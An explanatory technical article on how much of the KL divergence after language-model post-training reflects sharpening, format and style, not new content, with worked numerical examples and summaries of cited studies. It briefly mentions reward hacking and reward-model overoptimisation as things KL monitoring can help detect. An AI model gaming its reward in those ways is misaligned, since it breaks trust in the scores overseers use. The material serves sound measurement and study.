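# How much of the KL divergence after post-training comes from sharpening, format and style rather than new content

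## What KL divergence from a reference model measures

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model defines such a distribution by assigning a probability to every possible response to a prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When developers train an existing model further to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems, they often report how far it has moved from its starting point as a KL divergence in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A large value does not necessarily mean that the model has learned a great deal.

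Suppose someone asks two models for the capital of Australia. The original model answers "Canberra" in a plain sentence. The further-trained model also answers "Canberra", but opens with a friendly greeting and uses bullet points. If the original would open with that greeting once in a thousand attempts and the trained model does so nearly every time, the greeting adds about 6.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the KL divergence. A bullet marker that the original would use one time in fifty adds another 3.9. The word "Canberra" adds almost nothing, because both models were almost certain to write it. The total is nearly 11 nats, although both models give the same fact.

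### The training stages

A base model is a language model after pretraining, which trains it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers supply example responses and adjust the model to give them higher probability.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations, trained a reward model to predict those choices, and used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly widens the probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses.

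Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program instead of a judge to score responses. In an example from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), the program extracts the final answer from a solution and awards 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

KL divergence compares the trained model with a reference model, usually the base model or the checkpoint (saved copy) from just before the training stage in question.

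### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL

Write p for the trained model, q for the reference model and y for a response. The surprise of a response is minus the logarithm of its probability. Entropy is the average surprise of a model's outputs to the model itself:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

A model that always gives the same response has an entropy of zero, and one that spreads its probability evenly over n responses has an entropy of log n. Cross-entropy is the average surprise when the trained model writes and the reference model scores:

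H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y)

KL divergence is the difference between the two:

KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

KL divergence is the cross-entropy between two distributions minus the entropy of the first. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2025) shows that lowering the SFT loss lowers the KL divergence from the example responses to the model, because the loss is the cross-entropy between them and the entropy of the examples is fixed. KL divergence from a reference model can rise either because the trained model's entropy falls or because the reference model assigns lower probability to the trained model's outputs.

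Nobody can add up the terms for every possible response. What makes KL workable for language models is a chain rule, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*:

KL(p‖q) = average over y written by p of Σₜ KL( p(· | y₍<t₎) ‖ q(· | y₍<t₎) )

The trained model writes a response. At each position t, the per-token KL measures how much the trained model's next-token distribution differs from the reference model's, given the same preceding text y₍<t₎. Adding these values along each response and averaging the totals over many responses gives the KL for whole responses.

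In a three-token example response, the first token is either a greeting or the word "The", the second is either a bullet or plain text, and the third is the answer.

| Position | Trained model | Reference model | Per-token KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | greeting 0.9, "The" 0.1 | greeting 0.1, "The" 0.9 | 1.758 |
| Layout, after a greeting | bullet 0.8, plain 0.2 | bullet 0.2, plain 0.8 | 0.832 |
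| Layout, after "The" | bullet 0.2, plain 0.8 | bullet 0.2, plain 0.8 | 0 |
| Answer | Canberra 0.95, Sydney 0.05 | Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.10 | 0.017 |

The opening contributes 0.9 log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.9) = 1.758. The two models' layouts differ only after a greeting, and 90% of the trained model's responses have one, so layout contributes 0.9 × 0.832 = 0.749. The answer contributes 0.017, for a total of 2.52 nats. The only improvement in substance is that the trained model names the wrong city half as often as before, and this accounts for less than 1% of the KL.

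### The choices behind a reported figure

KL is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the example gives 1.86 nats instead of 2.52, because only one in ten of the reference model's responses begins with a greeting and so reaches the point where the layouts differ. Researchers usually call KL(trained‖reference) the reverse KL and KL(reference‖trained) the forward KL. The two are nearly equal for small changes, and *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) states that they match to second order around the reference model. They differ more when training introduces something new. If 5% of a trained model's responses are of a kind that had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model, and everything else keeps its old proportions, the reverse KL is 0.49 nats and the forward KL is 0.05. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) simulated this kind of new output mixed with harmless drift, and found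 that the reverse KL clearly flagged the new output in 63% of the settings and the forward KL in 22%. The forward KL is better for detecting what a model has stopped doing.

The KL divergence also depends on the choice of reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it from a model that had already been through SFT, whereas Shah and colleagues measured it from the base model when they trained Qwen2.5-7B. Measuring from the base model includes any style changes learned during SFT, such as greetings and bullet points, which measuring from the SFT model leaves out.

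Sampling temperature can alter the reference distribution without any training. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Ziegler and colleagues used their pretrained model at a temperature of 0.7 as the reference in their writing-style tasks. In the example, setting the reference model's temperature to 0.7 and leaving the trained model unchanged raises the KL at the opening from 1.76 to 2.54 nats.

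KL divergence also depends on the text used for the comparison. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used prompts from the task they were training on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends a fixed batch of neutral text, with its size, source and length reported so that others can match it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that their method changed a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts over a hundred times less than a rival method did, but they measured this only at the first generated token. That suits their purpose, but it would be a poor gauge of changes in the content of a model's answers and very sensitive to changes in how they begin, such as an added greeting.

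KL figures also differ in whether they are summed over the response or averaged per token, which is probably the easiest difference to miss. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 8 nats in an experiment with 24-token continuations, or about 0.33 nats per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports a mean of 0.082 nats per token after DPO, which it describes as mild drift. That looks about a hundred times smaller than 8 nats, but at that rate a 1,000-token response would total 82 nats. Even after conversion, the two figures are not really comparable, because the DPO figure was measured on ready-made correct completions to one extraction task, not on text the trained model wrote. The paper notes that drift on other tasks may be larger.

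The simplest estimator of KL divergence, K1, averages log [p(y)/q(y)] over responses sampled from the trained model. It is unbiased but noisy, and single samples can be negative. In the three-token example, a response that opens with "The" scores −2.20 at the first position, where the true KL divergence is 1.76. The K3 estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds r − 1 to each sample, where r = q(y)/p(y). This leaves the expected value unchanged and prevents negative samples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) instead reports half the squared log ratio, which is also never negative but is biased. At the first position in the example, it gives 2.41 for every sample, which is 37% too high.

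Amini and colleagues sample the responses but compute the KL at each position exactly, over the whole vocabulary. They tested this on a small model trained to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, their estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.11, against 0.16 for K1. Schulman's correction, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54, and Amini and colleagues attribute its bias to numerical instability. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a K3 routine, the K3 estimate is unbiased only on tokens that the sampling model produced, and on any other text it estimates neither direction of KL.

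Two papers' KL figures are therefore comparable only if all of these choices match. A paper can state them in a few lines. *Features as Rewards* (2026), for example, reports mean per-token KL in both directions, each measured on completions from the model whose distribution comes first in the formula.

Some researchers avoid part of the trouble with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

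JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q)

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives three reasons for using JS divergence. JS is symmetric. It cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, so a few extreme tokens cannot dominate an average. It also stays defined when one model gives a token zero probability, as happens when researchers keep only the most likely tokens at each position. At the opening of the example, the JS divergence is 0.37 nats and the KL is 1.76. If the reference model's chance of a greeting fell from one in ten to one in a million, the KL would rise to 12.1 nats, while the JS divergence would stay below 0.69. However, per-token JS values do not add up to the JS divergence of the whole response, so they indicate how many positions changed appreciably but give much less information about how improbable the new text was under the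 old model.

### Why practitioners track it

KL entered language-model training as a penalty. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted it from the reward, so that the model was trained to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, r the reward model's score and β the strength of the penalty. They wanted it to keep the outputs varied, and to keep them within the range where the reward model's scores could be trusted. In the style tasks it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the people judging the samples were asked only about style.

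Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of a post-training course that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents now omit the KL penalty, including those for GLM-5 and the Kimi models. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL coefficient of zero. Others keep a small penalty. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026), for example, used a coefficient of 0.001.

Even when training has no KL penalty, people monitor KL as a gauge of drift. Lambert shows a healthy training run that logs KL with β set to zero, and says that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL on a new task predicts how much a model forgets of its old ones. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert quotes from their work is for a small image classifier. In language models the R² was 0.71, so KL is still a useful predictor but leaves a good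 deal of the variation in forgetting unexplained.

KL does not measure how much a model has learned. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change in ways that raise KL without affecting the reward, and that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while barely raising KL. They advise against using KL to compare different training methods. Even a large gain in ability can come from giving good responses more often. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that under a strong KL penalty, reinforcement learning mainly reweights responses the base model could already produce, so that rare good responses become common.

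A correct proof that the reference model found once in a thousand attempts, and that the trained model finds nearly every time, adds 6.9 nats to the KL divergence, the same as the greeting did. KL alone therefore cannot show how much of a reported divergence reflects new content, meaning answers, facts, methods or decisions that the reference model did not already offer, and how much comes from greater certainty, layout, length and tone. Much of the evidence rests on a second measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) notes that pass@k concerns the probability on correct answers and does not measure how training rearranged the rest.

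## Sharpening and collapse: how each adds to KL

Sharpening happens when training makes a model more certain of what it already tended to write. It raises KL divergence even if the reference model already favoured every response that gained probability, and it can be separated from the other sources of KL without first deciding what counts as new content. Mode collapse is a wider term for any concentration of probability on few kinds of output, whether or not the reference model preferred them. Two trained models can lose the same amount of variety and still have KL divergences that differ by a factor of eight, depending on which outputs gained probability.

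### Entropy drop and surprise shift

With p again for the trained model and q for the reference model, adding and subtracting the reference model's own entropy, H(q), in KL(p‖q) = H(p, q) − H(p) gives

KL(p‖q) = [H(q) − H(p)] + [H(p, q) − H(q)]

The left-hand bracket is the entropy drop, which is how much less spread out the trained model's outputs are than the reference model's. The right-hand bracket is the surprise shift, which is how much more surprising the trained model's outputs are under the reference model than the reference model's own outputs. Either bracket can be negative, but their sum is always at least zero.

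Suppose we ask a reference model what to cook tonight, and it suggests pasta with probability 0.5, soup with 0.25, and curry and salad with 0.125 each. Its entropy is 1.21 nats. If we square these probabilities and rescale them to add up to 1, we get a sharpened model. If we then give curry the large probability that pasta has in the sharpened model, and shuffle the other probabilities among the remaining dishes, we get a model that has collapsed onto a dish the reference model seldom suggested.

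| Trained model | Pasta, soup, curry, salad | Entropy drop | Surprise shift | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.39 | −0.27 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed onto curry | 0.182, 0.045, 0.727, 0.045 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Evened out | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −0.17 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The sharpened and collapsed models have the same four probabilities in a different order, so their entropies are identical and only the surprise shift distinguishes them. The sharpened model mostly suggests pasta, which is less surprising under the reference model than that model's own average suggestion, and this cancels about two thirds of the entropy drop. The collapsed model mostly suggests curry, which is more surprising than that average, so the surprise shift adds to the entropy drop. The evened-out model has a larger KL than the sharpened one, even though its entropy rose.

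Estimating the entropy drop and the surprise shift takes little more work than estimating KL. Researchers need to score samples from the trained model under both models, and samples from the reference model under the reference model itself. If a paper reports KL and both entropies, readers can calculate the surprise shift by subtracting the entropy drop from KL.

### The tempered family

Squaring is one case of a more general operation. For any number α, the tempered distribution is

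q_α(y) = q(y)^α / Z(α), where Z(α) = Σ q(y)^α

At α = 1 the tempered distribution is the reference model. Above 1, probability shifts from unlikely responses to likely ones, and as α grows without limit, all of it ends up on the single most likely response. Between 0 and 1 the distribution flattens, at 0 it is uniform, and below 0 the ranking of responses reverses. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) define sharpening as reweighting that favours what is already likely under the reference distribution. They propose the tempered distribution with α above 1, which they call the power distribution, as a natural way to do it.

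Sharpening of this kind always makes the surprise shift negative. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that as α rises, the average of any score changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under q_α, between that score and log q(y). If the score is log q(y) itself, the covariance is a variance, which cannot be negative, so the outputs become steadily less surprising under the reference model. A trained model with a positive surprise shift therefore cannot be its reference tempered with α above 1, however its entropy has changed.

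Sharpening can add only a limited amount of KL. The limit is reached when all the probability moves to the top response, and it equals minus the logarithm of that response's original probability. For the dinner model this is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so sharpening alone cannot produce the KL of 0.97 that follows the collapse onto curry. The limit is much less useful for longer outputs. For a response made of 100 independent choices like this one, squaring the probabilities would add 12.3 nats, and further sharpening could bring the total to 69 nats. Pure sharpening can therefore produce a large KL, as long as the responses are long and the reference model spread its probability over several options at many points.

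Most trained models will not be exact tempered copies of their reference, so the useful question is how much of the KL the best-fitting α accounts for. Finding it means choosing α to minimise

KL(p‖q_α) = −H(p) + α H(p, q) + log Z(α)

This is convex in α, and its slope is zero where H(p, q) = H(q_α, q). In words, the best-fitting tempered distribution is the one whose outputs are exactly as surprising to the reference model as the trained model's are. Call that value α*. Since log q_α*(y) − log q(y) is (α* − 1) log q(y) minus a constant, and the average of log q(y) is the same under p and under q_α*, the average of the whole difference is the same too. Hence

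KL(p‖q) = KL(q_α*‖q) + KL(p‖q_α*)

This is the Pythagorean theorem for exponential families (sets of distributions made by multiplying a starting distribution by the exponential of a weighted score), where KL corresponds to squared distance. Tempering accounts for KL(q_α*‖q), and KL(p‖q_α*) is the residual. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general identity with an arbitrary reward in place of log q. The split above is the special case in which the two average scores are equal.

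For the sharpened dinner model, α* is 2 and the residual is zero. For the model that collapsed onto curry, α* is about −0.85. The formula still splits its 0.97 nats into 0.50 and 0.47, but the 0.50 comes from a distribution that ranks the reference model's suggestions in reverse order. Sharpening requires α to be at least 1. Under that constraint, the best fit is the reference model itself, so the entire 0.97 nats is residual and none of it is sharpening.

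In a less extreme case, which is probably closer to what training does, the trained model suggests pasta with probability 0.7, curry with 0.2, and soup and salad with 0.05 each. Sharpening explains only 0.03 of the 0.20 nats of KL, with a best fit of α* = 1.45, even though pasta is still the favourite, with a higher probability than before, and entropy has fallen by 0.34 nats. Most of the KL comes from curry becoming more likely than soup.

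Tempering is a narrow definition of sharpening, so the residual can include changes that most people would also call sharpening. If a model stops suggesting curry and salad, its two least likely options, and keeps pasta and soup at their old ratio of two to one, the KL is 0.29 nats, but the best-fitting α explains only half of it. The residual could also come from style rather than new content, since the KL would be the same if the four options were four ways of greeting the user.

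The split is also much harder to compute for a real model than the entropy drop and surprise shift. Finding α* requires knowing how surprising the tempered model's outputs would be, and calculating that exactly would require summing q(y)^α over every possible response, which is infeasible. Karan and Du instead sample from an approximation. Their method drafts a response, picks a random position and rewrites everything from there on. It then accepts or rejects the rewrite by comparing the two versions' probabilities raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the rewriting procedure was to propose each one. Repeating the rewrite step many times brings the samples closer to the tempered distribution.

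### Tempering whole responses is not lowering the temperature

Adjusting a language model's temperature setting can't replace this work. Temperature raises next-token probabilities to a power, so a setting of 0.5 squares them. But squaring each token's probability and rescaling at every step gives a different result from squaring the probability of each whole response and rescaling once.

Suppose the first token of a response is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. A has only one possible continuation, while B has ten equally likely ones, so each response that starts with B has probability 0.06. A per-token temperature of 0.5 squares the token probabilities and renormalizes them, so A's probability falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives A a weight of 0.16 and each of B's ten responses a weight of 0.0036, so A's probability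 rises to 0.16/0.196, or 0.82.

| | Probability of A | Entropy | Surprise to the reference model | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 0 |
| Each token squared | 0.31 | 2.21 | 2.23 | 0.02 |
| Whole responses squared | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.26 | 0.36 |

In this example, lowering the temperature made whole responses more varied and less likely under the reference model, because it favoured B, the more likely first token, which has ten different continuations. Although the low-temperature model is sharper at every token, its distribution over whole responses is exactly the reference distribution tempered with α = 0.79, which makes it flatter.

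Karan and Du trace the discrepancy to the order of two operations. Whole-response tempering raises the probability of each possible future to a power and then adds them up, whereas low temperature adds them up first and then raises the total to a power. It therefore favours tokens with many mediocre continuations, and whole-response tempering favours tokens with a few very likely ones. Tomihari and Sato give the exact size of the gap. Going from per-token to whole-response tempering multiplies the odds of token a over token b by

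exp[(α − 1)(H_α(b) − H_α(a))]

where H_α(a) is the Rényi entropy of the text that follows a, a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to likely outcomes. In the example, A's continuation has a Rényi entropy of zero and B's have log 10, so the odds change by a factor of ten, from 0.44 to 4.4. The two procedures agree only when the product of the rescaling factors along a response is the same for every response, as *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. That would hold if the tokens were independent of one another, but it generally fails for language. A later paper that shares Karan and Du's main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), shows that the two results can have almost no overlap even with two-token responses. Raising α to 10 in the example has this effect. A's probability is then under 2% token by token and above 99.9999% over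 whole responses.

The two procedures seem more alike than this in ordinary text. Tomihari and Sato sampled solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. The solutions' average surprise under the same model was 0.316 nats per token at the normal temperature, 0.061 at a temperature of 0.25, and 0.077 with an approximate sampler for whole-response tempering at α = 4. Both methods gave a clearly negative surprise shift per token, but these averages don't show what happened to complete solutions.

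Whole-response tempering also tends to favour short responses, because each extra token can only reduce a response's probability (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*). A model that only became terser in training can therefore look sharpened by this measure.

### What KL-regularised training aims for

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a known ideal result, which shows when training should produce sharpening and when it should produce something else. Averaged over responses, the penalised reward from the previous section is

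J(p) = average reward under p − β KL(p‖q)

Define a target distribution p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence from any model p to this target is

KL(p‖p*) = KL(p‖q) − (average reward under p)/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*). Only the KL term depends on p, and the KL divergence is smallest only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique best model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this proof to argue that training with a KL penalty is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximising a reward subject to a penalty.

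If the reward is the reference model's own log-probability, r(y) = log q(y), the target becomes q(y) × q(y)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to 1. Tomihari and Sato show that this is the tempered distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1 squares the reference model's probabilities before rescaling. Such training is pure sharpening, and a later section covers some experiments that train models towards this kind of target.

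With any other reward the outcome depends on how the reward relates to what the reference model preferred. Any distribution over the same responses is the target for some reward, namely β log[p(y)/q(y)], and that includes the model that collapsed onto curry. The training method alone therefore does not determine whether the result is a sharpened model. For two responses a and b, the formula gives

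log[p*(a)/p*(b)] = log[q(a)/q(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* uses this to explain why behaviour can seem to change suddenly. A response that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes the more likely of the two once its reward is higher by more than 6.9β. When β is 0.1, that threshold is 0.69.

In RLVR, all correct responses earn the same reward, so the target distribution raises their probabilities by the same factor and preserves their relative proportions. As the KL penalty β approaches zero, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. He shows that this model has the smallest KL from the reference of any model that is always correct. That KL equals minus the logarithm of the reference model's success rate. Any additional KL in an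 always-correct model comes from rearranging probability among correct answers.

In one of Dymetman's small examples, three correct answers have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.50. The filtered model has a KL of 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the 0.10 answer has the same perfect score but a KL of 2.30 nats. The extra 1.61 nats comes from collapse onto the correct answer that was least likely under the reference model, which the reward does not discourage without a KL penalty.

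A weak penalty may not prevent this either. Real networks cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only approximate it. Dymetman argues that when β is small, training will lead to whichever attainable model is correct most often, however unevenly it spreads its probability across answers. He compares a model that is 93% correct and close to the filtered model in its proportions with one that is 98% correct and puts 0.88 of its probability on a single answer. Their KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22 nats. Setting their penalised rewards equal gives a β of about 0.064, below which the second model has the higher penalised reward. The argument uses toy distributions, so it does not establish how often this happens in large models.

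Preference training can cause collapse even without such an approximation error. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) considers two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, where 80% of raters prefer one of them. The standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of log 4. With β = 0.1, which is within the usual range, the odds become 4^10 to 1, and the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. The KL is almost exactly log 2, or 0.69 nats. None of this comes from sharpening, because the reference model gave both responses the same probability. If the responses differ only in a synonym, the KL doesn't reflect new content either, and twenty independent choices of that kind would add 13.9 nats.

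Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which uses a single weight both to discourage text that is unlikely under the reference model and to reward variety. They give the two effects separate weights, *b* for the first and *a* for the second, and the target distribution becomes proportional to q(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a). When every response has the same reward and *b* is twice *a*, the target is again the squared reference model, rescaled. Raising *a* relative to *b* flattens the distribution and protects minority responses, but raising it too far lowers quality.

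Papers disagree on whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the target gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model could produce, and concludes that a model trained this way cannot collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with a weak penalty, or with equal rewards for all correct answers, the target is usually concentrated, so a collapsed model can be the correct solution. The proof is sound, but the guarantee is very weak. In the example with the raters, the minority's choice still has a nonzero probability of about one in a million, so users would almost never see it.

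### The KL of choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a useful reference point for comparing KL values. The reference model generates n responses to a prompt, and a scoring rule selects the best. This produces a new distribution of responses without any training, and the KL of that distribution from the reference has a simple formula.

Let u be the proportion of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For responses drawn at random, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A response with rank u wins only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1), and any of the n draws can be the winner. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a response by n u^(n−1), the ratio given in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winners. Among them log u averages −1/n,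 so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula does not depend on the scoring rule. Choosing the longest of 16 responses adds about 1.84 nats of KL, provided two responses rarely have the same length. Choosing the most accurate, the politest or the one with the most commas adds the same amount if ties are equally rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula in a different way that shows why. Any continuous score is a relabelling of the same random ranks, and relabelling does not change KL.

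Researchers long treated the formula as exact. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that it is in general an upper bound, because language models can produce the same response twice. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5, always picking the better one gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The true value can't exceed that, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. For long responses the error is negligible. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response, so with n = 16 and no response likelier than one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats. The true value also falls below the bound when the scoring rule gives many different responses the same score, as a pass-or-fail check does.

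Best-of-n sampling produces exactly the distribution that KL-regularised training targets when the reward is log u and β = 1/(n − 1), because the factor u^(n−1) equals exp[(n − 1) log u]. For best-of-16, β is 1/15.

Under this formula, KL grows slowly with n. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives only 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats by selection would take an n of about 60,000. The greeting and the bullet marker in the Canberra example together added more than 10 nats, so a KL of that size does not necessarily mean a large amount of optimisation.

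Every tie-free rule gives the same KL, 1.84 nats for n = 16, but the rules can be partly distinguished by their entropy drop and surprise shift. If the rule picks the response with the highest probability under the reference model, the surprise shift is negative and entropy falls by more than 1.84 nats. If it picks by an arbitrary code unrelated to probability, the surprise shift is zero and entropy falls by 1.84 nats. Picking the longest response usually makes the surprise shift positive, because longer texts are less probable, and entropy then falls by less than 1.84 nats or rises.

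## How much post-training narrows a model's outputs

Post-trained models usually have fewer plausible ways to continue a text than their base models. This narrowing appears in the KL as a drop in entropy. Researchers can estimate the drop from each model's own samples, without scoring one model's text under the other. In one broad set of measurements, it was roughly 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. The KL can be much smaller or larger than the entropy drop.

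### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, express entropy as a branching factor. For responses of N tokens it is

B = exp[H(p) / N]

A branching factor of 3 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it chose evenly among three tokens at every step. A factor of 1 means it always writes the same thing.

They sampled 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1. At each step they kept only the most likely tokens, up to 90% of the total probability. For short responses, they calculated the entropy at every position exactly. For longer ones, they used the average negative log probability of the tokens the model wrote, which approaches the average entropy as responses get longer. Small samples miss rare continuations, so the branching factors are lower bounds, and the ratio of two related models' branching factors is more reliable than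 either figure alone.

The main comparison was between base and aligned (post-trained) versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, two of Meta's open model families. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories and continuations of random strings. The base models' branching factors were roughly two to five times those of the aligned models. At the start of a response, the difference was often about tenfold, with 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one. Alignment affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of information in the prompt did.

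Base models also narrow as they write, so not all narrowing comes from post-training. Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then fell again in both base and aligned models. Post-training lowers the branching factor throughout the response and makes its early fall steeper, so a fair comparison has to use the same positions in both models' responses.

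The base and aligned models also received different prompts, because the aligned ones used their official chat formatting. Mohammadi (2024) avoided this difference in part of *Creativity Has Left the Chat* by giving the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B the same plain text to continue. The chat version still had lower entropy, although Mohammadi counted only the five most likely tokens at each step. Its continuations of "Grace Hopper was" also fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered.

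The gap nearly disappears in some settings. On science and mathematics exam questions, with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, Llama-3-70B had a branching factor of 1.31 and its aligned version 1.28, a difference of only 0.02 nats per token. The lower temperature reduces both figures, so the worked examples may not account for all of the narrowing, but the base model's outputs were clearly narrow even without post-training.

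### Why the entropy drop is not the KL

The logarithm of a branching factor is the entropy per token, so a twofold reduction in the branching factor lowers entropy by 0.69 nats per token and a fivefold reduction lowers it by 1.61. If the drop held steady over a 200-token response, it would total between 139 and 322 nats. These totals omit the surprise shift, so they do not equal the KL.

Suppose a base model has twelve equally likely openings and also writes "Sure" once in a thousand attempts. If training makes it always use one of the twelve, the KL at that position is 2.5 nats. If training makes it always write "Sure", the KL is 6.9 nats. Entropy drops by 2.5 nats in both cases, and the surprise shift accounts for the other 4.4 nats in the second. The branching-factor estimate would ignore "Sure" in the base model because it discards the least likely tokens.

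The two entropies also come from different texts, because each model's branching factor is measured on its own output. Per-token KL instead compares both models on text that the trained model generated. A base model that spreads its probability over many possible next words in its own output may put nearly all of it on the actual next word of an aligned model's response. Per-token KL would then be close to zero for most of the response, despite the large gap in branching factor.

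### Nudging a base model

Yang and colleagues tested whether base models already contain such narrow paths. They suspected that alignment mainly steers a model towards stock openings, after which it would have been fairly predictable even without alignment. In a method they call nudging, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead.

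On a set of general user requests, most of the nudges came early in the response, and the large base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. On exam questions it fell more slowly, but still substantially. Nudging did not change the model's weights, so the low-entropy continuations must have been available to it once the right words were in place.

If alignment works mostly in this way, a large drop in entropy can come with a small KL. Suppose a base model opens with "Sure" one time in a hundred, and then always continues with the same 100 tokens. Otherwise it uses one other opening and chooses evenly among three tokens at each of the next 100 positions. Training makes it open with "Sure" every time. The branching factor falls from about 3 to 1, and entropy falls by 109 nats. The surprise shift is −104 nats, because the new response has much lower surprise under the base model than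 the base model's own average response. The KL is only 4.6 nats, all of it from the opening.

It is unclear how close real models come to this. Nudging replaces the base model's tokens where it is most uncertain, so some of the fall in branching factor may come from skipping the most open decisions. The fall does depend on which text is inserted, since random tokens raised the branching factor. The inserted words can also carry content. If the small model supplies "No" at the start of a reply, it determines the answer as well as the style. Two models can also be equally narrow while writing quite different things, so showing that the nudged model's output distribution matches the aligned model's would require measuring the KL divergence between them.

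### Which training stage narrows most

Some developers release checkpoints from several stages of post-training, so researchers can measure the narrowing at each stage. Yang and colleagues did this on a story-writing task for OLMo-2, a family of fully open models, and for a second set of checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects. The conversions to nats below treat each percentage as a reduction relative to the previous checkpoint.

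| Models | Reduction from SFT | Further reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 42.3% (0.55 nats per token) | 20.5% (0.23) |
| OLMo-2 13B | 14.9% (0.16) | 25.6% (0.30) |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF | 42.0%, from 4.05 to 2.35 (0.54) | 7.7%, from 2.35 to 2.17 (0.08) |

In the second set, reinforcement learning against a reward model with PPO also ended at 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly gathers new preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved more variety. SFT caused most of the narrowing in two of the three cases, but DPO caused more in the 13B model, so there is no general rule about which stage matters most. The story task has only eleven plots, which is weak evidence for ranking training methods.

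These results show why the choice of reference model matters. In the second set, measuring from the SFT checkpoint would miss nearly nine tenths of the total fall in entropy per token.

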